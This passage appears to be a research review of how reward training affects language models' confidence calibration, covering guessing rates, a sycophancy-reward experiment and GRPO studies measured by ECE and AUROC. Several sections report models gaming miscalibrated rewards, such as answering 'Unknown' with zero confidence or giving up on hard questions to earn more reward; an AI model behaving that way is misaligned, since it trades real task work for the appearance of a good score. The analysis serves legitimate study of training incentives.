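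Kalai and colleagues' experiment also revealed overconfidence. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but without the error-reduction method, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 for wrong answers. They would have scored higher by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right, although the prompt made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. The experiment tested only finished models, so it can't show whether reward training caused the excess guessing.

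### How often leading models guess

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the firm Artificial Analysis, measures guessing directly. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, including refusals. For example, if a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, gets 200 wrong and declines the other 200, its rate is 50%.

The table's earlier figures come from *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*, and those for spring 2026 come from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*.

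| Company | Late 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | – | GPT-5.5: 86% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro: 88% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview: 50% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 48% | Claude Opus 4.7: 36% |

Developers of leading models use reward training extensively, yet the models' guessing rates for spring 2026 range from 36% to 86%. The rates should be similar if reward training pushed every model towards guessing with similar force. Rates also change quickly within one company. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports a fall from 92% to 51% between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, along with a modest rise in accuracy. Developers' other choices can evidently outweigh or reverse any effect reward training has on guessing.

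The figures don't identify those choices. The models differ in their training data, rewards, supervised examples of refusal and amount of reasoning, and companies disclose little about any of these. The comparison also doesn't include the same models before reward training.

A model can achieve a low rate by declining questions it would have answered correctly, so a low rate is not evidence of good calibration either. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. When The Decoder reported GPT-5.5's rate, it was 86%, but the model also had the highest accuracy of any model. It answered 57% of the questions correctly and about 37% wrongly, and declined 6%.

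Some prominent grading schemes now discourage guessing. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says that the firm's overall index gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on this test and 5% to the share of non-correct responses that are refusals. For the model with 600 right answers, 200 wrong ones and 200 refusals, replacing a refusal with a right answer adds about 0.0037 points to the index, while replacing it with a wrong answer subtracts 0.0125. Answering instead of refusing therefore raises the model's expected score only if the answer has more than a 77% chance of being right.

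### A reward for agreeing with false statements

A more extreme faulty reward gives the model higher scores for endorsing errors. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) compared three versions of Qwen3-8B. The first had no further training. The second had SFT on 3,000 general-knowledge questions with correct answers, as a control for the effect of fine-tuning itself. The third had GRPO training on the same questions, but each prompt suggested a wrong answer and asked the model whether it agreed.

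The GRPO reward was +1 for agreeing with the user, −1 for contradicting them and +0.2 for doing neither. A second reward added as much as 0.5 for words such as "certainly" and "definitely". Training lasted 750 steps, with four responses per prompt and a KL penalty of β = 0.1.

Sahoo then gave all three versions the same 1,000 MMLU questions, without suggesting any answers, and measured each version's confidence as the probability of its most likely answer letter.

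| Version | ECE (95% interval) | Accuracy | ECE after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.097 (0.075–0.126) | 55.6% | 0.060 |
| SFT on correct answers | 0.099 (0.081–0.130) | 53.9% | 0.037 |
| GRPO for agreement | 0.103 (0.082–0.135) | 54.9% | 0.042 |

ECE rose by only 0.006 compared with the untrained version, with p = 0.38. If the two versions were equally well calibrated, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 38% of the time. The comparison with SFT gave p = 0.41. Sahoo acknowledges that neither difference is statistically significant. The "calibration collapse" in the paper's title refers to a state the trend might lead to.

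For the recalibration, Sahoo used 200 of the questions to fit a correction to the four letter probabilities and tested it on the other 800. Sahoo presents the gap between 0.042 and 0.037 as miscalibration that the correction could not remove. But the gap is small compared with the uncertainty in the original ECE values, and the version with no further training had the highest ECE after correction. When Sahoo fitted the correction on only 50 questions, the agreement-trained version had a lower ECE than the SFT version (0.077 against 0.108).

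The paper reports no measure of agreement after training, so it is unclear whether the training made the model sycophantic. Before training, the model had corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts. Training also gave the full reward of +1 to any response that repeated the planted answer without using a listed word of disagreement, so some corrections could earn it.

The KL penalty is unlikely to explain the small effect. Agreeing earned 2 points more than contradicting, so at β = 0.1 the optimal policy's odds of agreeing rather than contradicting are about 485 million (e^20) times the reference model's. If the model did not become much more agreeable, the training was probably too short or the reward was too easy to satisfy in other ways.

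This test might not have detected a change even if the training had worked. The reward favoured agreement and words of certainty, but Sahoo measured the probabilities of answer letters on questions where no user had expressed an opinion. A test of stated confidence, or of questions with a suggested answer, would have been closer to what was rewarded.

If the sampling errors of the two versions are independent, the intervals are compatible with a change in ECE between a fall of about 0.03 and a rise of about 0.04. It is therefore unlikely that this run raised the model's ECE as much as full post-training did in the work of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who found rises of between 0.05 and 0.36. But a single short run on one model that had already been through post-training can't rule out a smaller effect, or a larger one after longer training or in other models.

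## What happens when only correctness is rewarded

Three papers report expected calibration error (ECE) before and after training models on a correctness-only reward, and it fell in 40 of their 42 comparisons. The models' confidence often rose, but their accuracy usually rose faster. Researchers who train models this way usually conclude that it makes the models more overconfident, but their own figures are less clear.

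### Confidence during a GRPO run

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO for about 120 steps on DeepScaler, a collection of mathematics problems. The model ran in non-thinking mode, which skips the long reasoning Qwen3 can produce before answering. During training, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

This confidence comes from the probabilities of the tokens in the response. The paper's formula multiplies these probabilities, but the product for a 1,000-token response would reach 0.88 only if its typical token had a probability of 99.99%. The reported values are therefore more likely to be per-token averages, which aren't directly comparable with accuracy.

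Because higher accuracy can lower ECE by itself, Ma and colleagues also report a positive calibration error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. The table shows averages over five sets of competition problems.

| Reading | Version | Accuracy | ECE | Positive calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Before training | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.776 |
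| Token probabilities | After GRPO | 60.4% | 0.263 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence | Before training | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence | After GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

The values shown here, 0.263 and 0.776, are the averages of the paper's results for the five sets. The paper prints them as 0.248 and 0.796.

The conclusion that GRPO made the model more overconfident depends on the positive calibration error for token probabilities, which rose from 0.312 to 0.362. On AIME24, a set of hard contest problems, it rose from 0.431 to 0.505. These figures conflict with the paper's definition, which makes positive calibration error a part of ECE, so it can't exceed ECE. Ma and colleagues may have averaged over only the overconfident answers, which would explain the conflict. Suppose every answer is overconfident by 0.3 before training, and afterwards half are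 overconfident by 0.4 and the rest are calibrated. ECE then falls from 0.3 to 0.2, while the average over the overconfident answers rises from 0.3 to 0.4.

Both errors fell for stated confidence. The training prompts didn't ask for confidence, so nothing rewarded it directly. If stated confidence was too high in every bin, its average is accuracy plus ECE, which gives 90% before training and 95% after. Confidence rose by about 5 percentage points and accuracy by 11, so the model became less overconfident. But its stated confidence became almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.53.

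A separate GRPO run on programming problems, however, improved ranking. AUROC rose on all three test sets, from 0.70 to 0.77 on average, and ECE fell on two of them. Ma and colleagues also trained two other models on the mathematics problems. ECE fell on all five test sets for Qwen3-14B and on four of the five for Llama 3.1 8B.

### A final answer that copies the reasoning

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO with SFT on tasks where the model chooses from a short list. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 500 multiple-choice questions about common sense, or on 500 messages to classify as safe or unsafe. They tested each model on new examples from the same dataset and on a second dataset of the same kind. They measured confidence as the probability of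 the token that gives the final decision. The table shows averages over the three models and four datasets.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80.1% | 0.182 |
| SFT | 83.2% | 0.063 |
| GRPO | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| GRPO with a correction | 86.3% | 0.085 |

The models were already extremely overconfident before the RLVR training that Yaldiz and colleagues say "produces extremely overconfident models". GRPO lowered expected calibration error in all 12 comparisons, which they attribute mostly to higher accuracy. The averages are consistent with this. If confidence was too high in every bin, average confidence rose from 98.3% to 99.3% while average accuracy rose by 6 points.

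The SFT models did much better on ECE than the GRPO models, but they also gave their decision immediately, while the GRPO models reasoned first. Two further tests suggest that some of the difference in ECE comes from the reasoning.

In the first test, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each question from the untrained models. Between 95% and nearly 100% of these responses gave the final decision a probability above 0.99, whether or not the decision was right. GRPO can only reinforce responses that the model produces, so it had almost no moderately confident decisions to reinforce.

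In the second test, Yaldiz and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different decision. The model switched to the new decision in 92% to 100% of cases, again giving it a probability close to 1. They conclude that the final token only extracts a decision the model has already made in its reasoning.

This makes the final token's probability a poor measure of the model's uncertainty. Suppose a model's reasoning leads to A in 60% of samples and to B in 40%, and the final token has a probability of 99% either way. The model would look 99% confident in any single sample, but a researcher who compared samples would see the uncertainty.

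Their correction removes the GRPO update from the decision token and trains that token with cross-entropy instead. After a right decision, the target is a probability of 1 for that decision. After a wrong one, the target is an equal probability for every option. If a decision has a chance p of being right and there are K options, the best probability for it is

p + (1 − p)/K.

The best value is always above p unless p is 1, so the correction still rewards some overconfidence. With two options and p = 0.88, the best value is 0.94. On the models' safety training data, accuracy was 88% to 90% and ECE was still 0.07 to 0.09.

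All the models in this experiment started out overconfident. Yaldiz and colleagues expect GRPO to make a calibrated model overconfident too, because it would keep raising the probability of decisions that earn reward. They left testing this to future work.

### Training a model to judge its own answers

Xie and colleagues started three training runs from the same Qwen3-4B model, using the same questions in each. Four of the seven tasks were classification, where confidence was the probability of the chosen label. The others were school mathematics and two versions of TriviaQA, with and without retrieved documents. For these, confidence was the self-evaluation probability. Training also included self-evaluation. In the GRPO run, a correct "yes" or "no" earned a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earned 0.

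| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |

Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE after GRPO to higher accuracy. That is right for the classification tasks, where accuracy rose from 82% to 86% and average confidence rose only from 98% to 99%. But on TriviaQA without documents, ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.191 while accuracy stayed at 54%. Average confidence there dropped from 72% to 50%, so GRPO turned an overconfident model into a slightly underconfident one.

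The detailed results show why. The researchers sorted the TriviaQA answers by confidence and split them into ten equal groups. The table gives the average confidence and accuracy of the middle groups.

| Group, from least confident | Before training | After GRPO | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 23% / 24% | 0% / 17% | 23% / 15% |
| Fourth | 98% / 34% | 0% / 30% | 31% / 23% |
| Fifth | 100% / 45% | 1% / 44% | 46% / 44% |
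| Sixth | 100% / 59% | 96% / 67% | 64% / 64% |
| Seventh | 100% / 74% | 100% / 79% | 78% / 81% |

Under this reward for judgements, the best policy is to give a confidence of 0 when an answer's chance of being right is below 50% and 1 when it is above. Before training, the model's confidence jumped to nearly 1 in a group with only 34% accuracy. After GRPO, it jumped between the groups with 44% and 67% accuracy, which is consistent with a 50% threshold. The reward corrected the threshold but gave the model no reason to express confidence between 0 and 1.

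SFT trained the model on the same kind of judgements using cross-entropy, a proper scoring rule, and the model's confidence rose gradually with accuracy. The comparison with GRPO is good evidence for the part of the theory about the objective, because the model and the questions were the same. It also shows that sharpening does not always produce overconfidence, since GRPO made the TriviaQA judgements more extreme while lowering their average.

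The nearly unchanged AUROC also combines two opposite changes. It fell from 0.795 to 0.778 on the classification tasks and rose from 0.822 to 0.851 on the three self-evaluation tasks. GRPO made the model better at recognising its errors where the reward explicitly depended on doing so.

AUROC fell under DPO partly because of the training pairs. For mathematics and TriviaQA, the rejected response was an empty string, so the model could reduce the loss by preferring any answer to none. AUROC on mathematics fell from 0.773 to 0.629.

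The starting model limits what the experiment can show about reward training. Qwen3-4B had already gone through GRPO as its last training stage. Xie and colleagues attribute the poor calibration they found at the start to that stage, but they had no earlier version to compare it with. On the classification tasks, the model's average confidence was also already 98%, which left little room for it to rise.

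Xie and colleagues also tested four other models without training them. One of these, GLM-4-9B, had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.04 on the classification tasks, compared with 0.25 for Gemma 3 4B. They note that nearly all modern models finish with reinforcement learning. If GLM-4-9B did too, reward training does not always ruin the calibration of answer probabilities. Its self-evaluation was much worse, with an average ECE of 0.21, so the same model can look well or badly calibrated depending on the task and how its confidence is measured.

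SFT after reward training made the model's confidence more useful for deciding when to retrieve documents. Xie and colleagues built a system that retrieves documents for a TriviaQA question only when the model's confidence is below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered retrieval from 25% to only 31% with the original model, but from 2% to 84% with the SFT model. At a threshold of 0.7, the system retrieved documents for 58% of questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain from retrieving for every question.

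Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the original solutions to the school mathematics problems reduced accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, because those solutions didn't match the model's own way of reasoning. SFT on correct solutions that the model had written itself raised accuracy to 94.6%. The gains in calibration were measured on the same seven tasks used in training, so they may be smaller on other tasks.

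### Ranking within a question and between questions

Two newer experiments measure only ranking, meaning whether a model is more confident in right responses than in wrong ones. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They measured confidence by perplexity, which is low when the model gives the tokens of a response high probabilities. Perplexity is not a probability of being right, so they didn't report ECE and instead compared confidence in right and wrong responses to the same question. During training with GRPO, accuracy rose steadily while the ranking got steadily worse. The ranking also got worse with GSPO, a related algorithm.

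Wang and colleagues base their explanation on the gap in average log-probability per token between a right response and a wrong one. They prove that a simplified form of GRPO raises the average of these gaps. But a higher average can come with a worse ranking, though it doesn't have to. If three pairs each have a gap of 1, the average is 1 and every pair is in the right order. If the gaps become 10, −1 and −1, the average rises to 2.7, but only one pair is still in the right order. Wang and colleagues then changed the objective so that pairs with a large gap in the right direction count for less. This improved the ranking by up to 15% in the smaller model, with about the same accuracy or better.

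Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, found that the result depends on when they measured confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO and measured how concentrated its next-token probabilities were. When they took this measure before the model began to reason, its AUROC for predicting which problems the model would solve was 0.594 in the original model and 0.320 after GRPO. A value below 0.5 means that the trained model tended to be more certain before problems it went on to fail. This measure covers only the first token, so it may reflect how the model usually begins a solution more than its knowledge.

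After the reasoning, the pattern reversed. The researchers sampled many solutions to each problem, kept the most confident tenth, and took a majority vote among them. Compared with a vote among all the solutions, this raised the GRPO model's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%. It made almost no difference for the original model (46.2% to 46.4%) and lowered the accuracy of a version trained with SFT on another model's reasoning (59.8% to 54.4%). The GRPO model's largest gain came from a contest set with only 30 problems, so the exact size of that gain is uncertain.

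This result and the declining rankings that Wang and colleagues observed can both be true, though they seem to conflict. A vote among the most confident tenth of solutions depends only on the top of the ranking, whereas AUROC compares every correct response with every incorrect one. The two groups also used different models and confidence measures.

### Reasoning models that state their confidence

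*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable results. It compares six reasoning models, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer, with ordinary chat models from the same families. Each model chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models did better on all the calibration measures in 33 of 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, for example, GLM-4 had an ECE of 0.084 and its reasoning counterpart, GLM-Z1, had an ECE of 0.029, although their accuracy was almost the same.

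These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reward training, because the paired models differ in other ways and some of the reasoning models learned by imitating another model's reasoning. The published tables also give identical figures for QwQ and Qwen3's thinking mode. This is probably a copying error, and it means the results for one of the six models are unreliable.

Yoon and colleagues attribute the improvement to the reasoning text, and their other experiments support this. They edited the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and asked the model again for an answer and a confidence level.

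| Reasoning given to the model | ECE on TriviaQA | ECE on NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.195 |
| Without the part that assesses confidence | 0.063 | 0.187 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.262 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.341 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.359 |

The model was well calibrated only when its context included the alternatives it had considered. Ordinary chat models also became better calibrated, without any training, when the prompt contained three examples of this kind of reasoning. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029. Reward training may therefore make stated confidence more accurate indirectly, if it teaches a model to consider alternatives and write them down.

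Comparing R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with OR1-Preview comes closer to testing the reward itself, because Skywork made OR1-Preview by training the first model further with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. ECE rose slightly after this training, from 0.042 to 0.052 on TriviaQA and from 0.195 to 0.219 on NonambigQA, but the Brier score improved on five of the six datasets, so any harm to stated confidence was small.

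### Agreement between samples

Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning, and measured confidence as the share that gave the most common answer. They tested three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one trained with SFT, and one trained with SFT and then DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. Unlike most studies of post-training, this comparison starts from a base model and separates the two stages. However, DPO learns from preferences between responses, so the result doesn't show how rewarding only correctness would affect calibration.

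Their wider survey found that post-trained models were mostly overconfident. When reasoning step by step, however, the models were underconfident on school mathematics, though still overconfident on competition mathematics.

Suppose a model's most common answer to a school problem is right 98% of the time but appears in only 70% of samples. The model is underconfident by 28 points, and training that raises the share to 95% reduces the gap to 3 points. If the most common answer is right only 40% of the time, as might happen on harder problems, the same change increases overconfidence from 30 points to 55. Training that concentrates samples on the most common answer can therefore improve a model's calibration on easy questions and worsen it on hard ones.

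### Sorting the results

The table arranges the experiments that measured one model before and after correctness-only training.

| Reading of confidence | Experiment | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer label | Xie and colleagues, classification | 0.165 → 0.139 | 0.795 → 0.778 |
| Probability of the final decision token | Yaldiz and colleagues | 0.182 → 0.133 | – |
| Token probabilities over the response | Ma and colleagues, mathematics | 0.311 → 0.263 | 0.776 → 0.749 |
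| Token probabilities over the response | Ma and colleagues, programming | 0.339 → 0.287 | 0.698 → 0.767 |
| Self-evaluation probability | Xie and colleagues, other tasks | 0.161 → 0.131 | 0.822 → 0.851 |
| Stated confidence | Ma and colleagues, mathematics | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.609 → 0.532 |
| Concentration before reasoning | Li and colleagues | – | 0.594 → 0.320 |

Average expected calibration error (ECE) fell under every reading for which researchers measured it. Ma and colleagues report worse calibration and Xie and colleagues report a lower ECE because they used different metrics. Yaldiz and colleagues describe GRPO models as extremely overconfident after training, which is compatible with ECE having fallen during training.

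Yoon and colleagues measured the benefit of long reasoning, while Ma and colleagues trained and tested a model in a mode without it, so the good results for reasoning models don't contradict Ma and colleagues' results.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense express the common view that standard training degrades calibration because developers optimise accuracy and don't measure calibration. The evidence they cite compares base models with finished chat models. The experiments in the table start from models that had already been through post-training, most of which were already very overconfident. Both sets of results can be right if most of the loss of calibration happens earlier in post-training.

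The results on ranking still conflict. AUROC fell on mathematics and classification but rose on programming and self-evaluation, and no single interpretation or metric explains the difference. The trained models are also small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

The strong claim about reward optimisation makes its clearest prediction for a calibrated base model trained with a correctness-only reward, but none of these experiments trains such a model and then measures its ECE. Wang and colleagues started from base models but measured only ranking, and Nakkiran and colleagues compared a base model with versions trained on examples and preferences.

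## Rewards that pay for calibrated confidence

A correctness-only reward gives the same score whatever confidence a model states, but a developer can add a term that depends on it. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the model states a confidence q between 0 and 1 along with its answer. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². This is the correctness reward minus the squared error of the stated confidence, which is the Brier score of a single answer. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is

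p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

The squared term is zero only when q = p, so reporting the true probability maximises the average reward. That maximum is p², so an answer that is more likely to be correct gets a higher reward on average.

In the three-answer example, where A, B and C have chances of 60%, 30% and 10%, the output "A, 60%" gets an average reward of 0.36, compared with 0.20 for "A, 100%" and 0.09 for "B, 30%". The average reward is still linear in the policy's probabilities, and the best policy still puts all its probability on one output, "A, 60%", but the confidence it states is calibrated. This refutes the strong form of the claim for stated confidence.

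Any particular answer is either right or wrong, so the probability p is the share of right answers among cases the model can't tell apart. A model that had memorised the answers to its training questions would get the highest reward by stating 100% confidence on all of them, and it might do the same on new questions. The researchers limited this risk by going through the training questions only once.

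### Training with a squared-error term

The training questions came from HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from two paragraphs. Each prompt contained eight paragraphs. The researchers removed both relevant paragraphs from a third of the prompts and one from another third, so the model often lacked information it needed. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions with GRPO and no KL penalty. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and then its confidence.

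For comparison, they trained the same base model on correctness alone and asked for its confidence only at test time. They also trained a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier to predict whether that model's answers were right. The HotpotQA test questions came with both relevant paragraphs. The other six datasets included general knowledge, school mathematics and graduate-level science.

| Version | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other accuracy | Other ECE | Other AUROC |
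|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The squared-error reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one point. It also halved the error on the other datasets, to an ECE of 0.21, which is still large. The classifier's ECE was almost as low, but it was worse at ranking answers outside the training domain.

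Training on mathematics gave similar results. ECE on mathematics was 0.10 with the squared-error reward and 0.26 with correctness alone, and accuracy was almost equal (72.7% and 72.9%). On five datasets from other domains, ECE was 0.25 and 0.49 respectively. The method also worked on OLMo-2-7B, where ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09 instead of 0.38. It helped less on Qwen3-8B, where ECE was 0.23 instead of 0.36.

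The model trained with the squared-error term also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty, so the analysis rather than the reward might explain the improvement. The researchers tested this by changing the prompts. When the correctness-only model wrote the same kind of analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the model trained with the squared-error term skipped the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward.

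The correctness-only run is also informative because it started from a base model. Assuming confidence was too high throughout, average stated confidence on the other datasets rose from about 93% to nearly 100%, while accuracy barely changed. This rise may come mostly from how the researchers asked for confidence, rather than from a reward that doesn't depend on stated confidence. They prompted the base model to analyse its confidence, but obtained the trained model's confidence by adding a sentence after its answer. With the analysis prompt, the trained model's ECE on these datasets was 0.39, about the same as the base model's 0.40.

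### When a wrong answer earns more

Developers can't simply make the squared-error term stronger. If they multiply it by k, stating the true probability earns p − kp(1 − p) on average. With k = 2 this is

p(2p − 1),

which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. Suppose the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. Giving that answer and stating 30% earns 0.3 × (−0.4) = −0.12 on average. Writing nonsense and stating 0% earns exactly 0, because the answer is certain to be wrong and the stated confidence is accurate. With k = 1, the model's best answer would have earned 0.09, so trying would have been worthwhile. For any k above 1, giving up earns more than trying when p is below 1 − 1/k.

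*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models learn to do this. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with several rewards on four datasets. One was their own version of HotpotQA, with two paragraphs removed at random, which makes a question harder if those paragraphs were relevant. The table shows accuracy on that dataset by difficulty.

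| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.627 | 0.425 | 0.210 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 0.632 | 0.418 | 0.203 |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 0.530 | 0.232 | 0.096 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 0.202 | 0.062 | 0.020 |
| Squared error alone | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Doubling the squared-error penalty cut accuracy by 16% on the easy questions and by 54% on the hard ones, compared with training on correctness alone. The theory predicts this pattern, because the doubled penalty makes giving up worthwhile when the chance of success is below 50%, and more of the hard questions fall below that level. The logarithmic score lowers accuracy more because it makes giving up worthwhile at any chance below about 65%. Late in training, some models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

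The incentive did not always have this effect. On BigMath, a collection of mathematics problems, accuracy on the hard problems was 0.319 with the doubled term and 0.323 with correctness alone, although giving up would have earned more reward on many of them. On DeepMath-103K, another mathematics set, the doubled term reduced accuracy to zero at every level of difficulty. The incentive alone does not explain this, because trying still earns more reward on average than giving up on any problem the model solves more than half the time. We can therefore work out from the formula which behaviour earns the most reward, but not what a particular training run will learn. Tan and colleagues leave open the question of when models learn to give up.

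*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports the same split for the logarithmic score. In an artificial task of predicting the next of several random draws, the model always gave an invalid answer with confidence 0, but on HotpotQA it kept an accuracy of 59.5%. The researchers also continued training the correctness-only model on the squared error alone. Its ECE fell to 0.00, which is perfect calibration, but its accuracy also fell to zero.

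### Which rewards are sound

Tan and colleagues prove a general condition for avoiding this problem. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. The pair makes the true probability an optimal report and never makes a worse answer more profitable exactly when two conditions hold:

1. For some function w(c) that is never negative, f′(c) = (1 − c)w(c) and g′(c) = −c w(c).
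2. As c approaches 0, f(c) is at least as high as g(c).

The first condition makes the report calibrated. When the chance of being right is p, the average reward is pf(c) + (1 − p)g(c), and its slope in c is

w(c)(p − c).

The reward therefore rises until c reaches p and then falls. If w is zero somewhere, other values of c may be equally good. If the reward depends only on correctness, w is zero everywhere, so every stated confidence is optimal.

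The second condition ensures that answers more likely to be correct receive a higher average reward. When the model states the true probability p that its answer is correct, its average reward rises with p at the rate f(p) − g(p), the difference between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer at the same confidence. Because f never falls and g never rises, this difference is smallest at zero confidence, so only that point needs checking. With the ordinary squared-error term, right and wrong answers both receive 0 at zero confidence, so the reward only just passes. With the doubled term, a right answer receives −1 at zero confidence and a wrong one receives 0, so the reward fails. Under the logarithmic score, the reward for a right answer has no lower limit as confidence approaches zero, so a fixed bonus for correctness can't fix the problem. In practice, a developer can give the logarithmic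 term a small weight and forbid extreme confidences.

Averaging the threshold rule of Kalai and colleagues over many thresholds produces every sound reward, up to fixed bonuses. Weighting each threshold t by 2(1 − t) gives the squared-error reward exactly. A single threshold teaches a model much less. *Beyond Binary Rewards* tested a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, and ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, ten times as high as with the squared-error reward.

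### Rewards that favour overconfidence or underconfidence

The same confidence report maximises every sound reward, but these rewards differ in how heavily they penalise errors. The difference matters because training never reaches the optimum exactly. If a reward penalises errors in one direction only lightly, training does less to correct them.

Tan and colleagues arranged a range of sound rewards by this property. The correctness-only reward is at one end and carries no penalty for misstating confidence. Rewards whose weight w(c) shrinks as confidence rises come next, and they penalise overstatement less than understatement. The squared-error reward penalises both equally. A hybrid with f(c) = c and g(c) = c + ln(1 − c) is at the other end, and its weight grows without limit as confidence approaches 1. The table shows the average reward a model loses by misstating its confidence when its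 answer has a 70% chance of being right.

| Reward | Stating 90% | Stating 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Favours overconfidence (setting k = 4) | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| Squared error | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |

Tan and colleagues trained three small models with eight rewards from this range and measured accuracy minus average confidence, which is negative when a model is overconfident. Models trained on correctness alone were the most overconfident. Overconfidence generally shrank towards the hybrid end, except for Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, which they attribute to frequent formatting errors. On BigMath, the squared-error and hybrid rewards produced well-calibrated models. The trend supports the weak form of the claim about reward training, because overconfidence varied with the reward while the model, data and algorithm stayed the same.

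A sound reward can still harm accuracy. On DeepMath, Qwen2.5-3B solved 33% of the easy problems after training with the hybrid reward, compared with 53% after training on correctness alone. One possible reason is that sound rewards can add less for a right answer when the model is uncertain. At a stated confidence of 10%, a right answer earns 0.11 more than a wrong one under the hybrid reward and 0.20 more under the squared-error reward. Under correctness alone, the difference is always 1. The most accurate policy still earns the highest reward, but the model gains less by improving on questions it usually fails.

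### The dispute over accuracy

Ma and colleagues argue that any method that trains answers and confidence together inherently loses some accuracy. Their proposition concerns a policy whose average confidence is higher than its accuracy and which is more confident in its right responses than in its wrong ones. They conclude that the gradients for accuracy and calibration then have a negative inner product, so a small step towards higher accuracy makes calibration worse.

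Suppose half of a model's responses are right, and its confidence is 0.9 in the right ones and 0.7 in the wrong ones. Its average confidence is then 0.8, so it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Because the model is more confident in its right responses, moving one percentage point of probability from wrong responses to right ones raises average confidence by 0.2 points, which is the conflict that the proposition describes.

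But the same step also raises accuracy by one point, so overconfidence falls from 30 points to 29.2. The proof leaves this out because it treats the accuracy in the calibration loss as fixed. If the loss is the squared gap between average confidence and accuracy, the proof's formula gives an inner product of −0.03, while including the change in accuracy gives +0.12. The sign changes in every such case because confidence lies between 0 and 1, so replacing wrong responses with right ones can't raise average confidence by more than it raises accuracy. An overconfident model that improves in this way therefore becomes better calibrated, or at worst stays the same.

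The squared-error reward on individual responses has the same effect. In this example, the calibration term subtracts 0.01 from the reward for a right response and 0.49 from the reward for a wrong one, so it favours the right response. The calibration term can conflict with the correctness reward when confidence is low. If the model states 40% confidence for a right response and 20% for a wrong one, the term subtracts 0.36 and 0.04, which favours the wrong response. The correctness reward of 1 outweighs this difference, but the advantage of being right shrinks to 0.68. Any conflict should therefore appear on hard questions where the model has learned to state low confidence, which is not the case the proposition describes.

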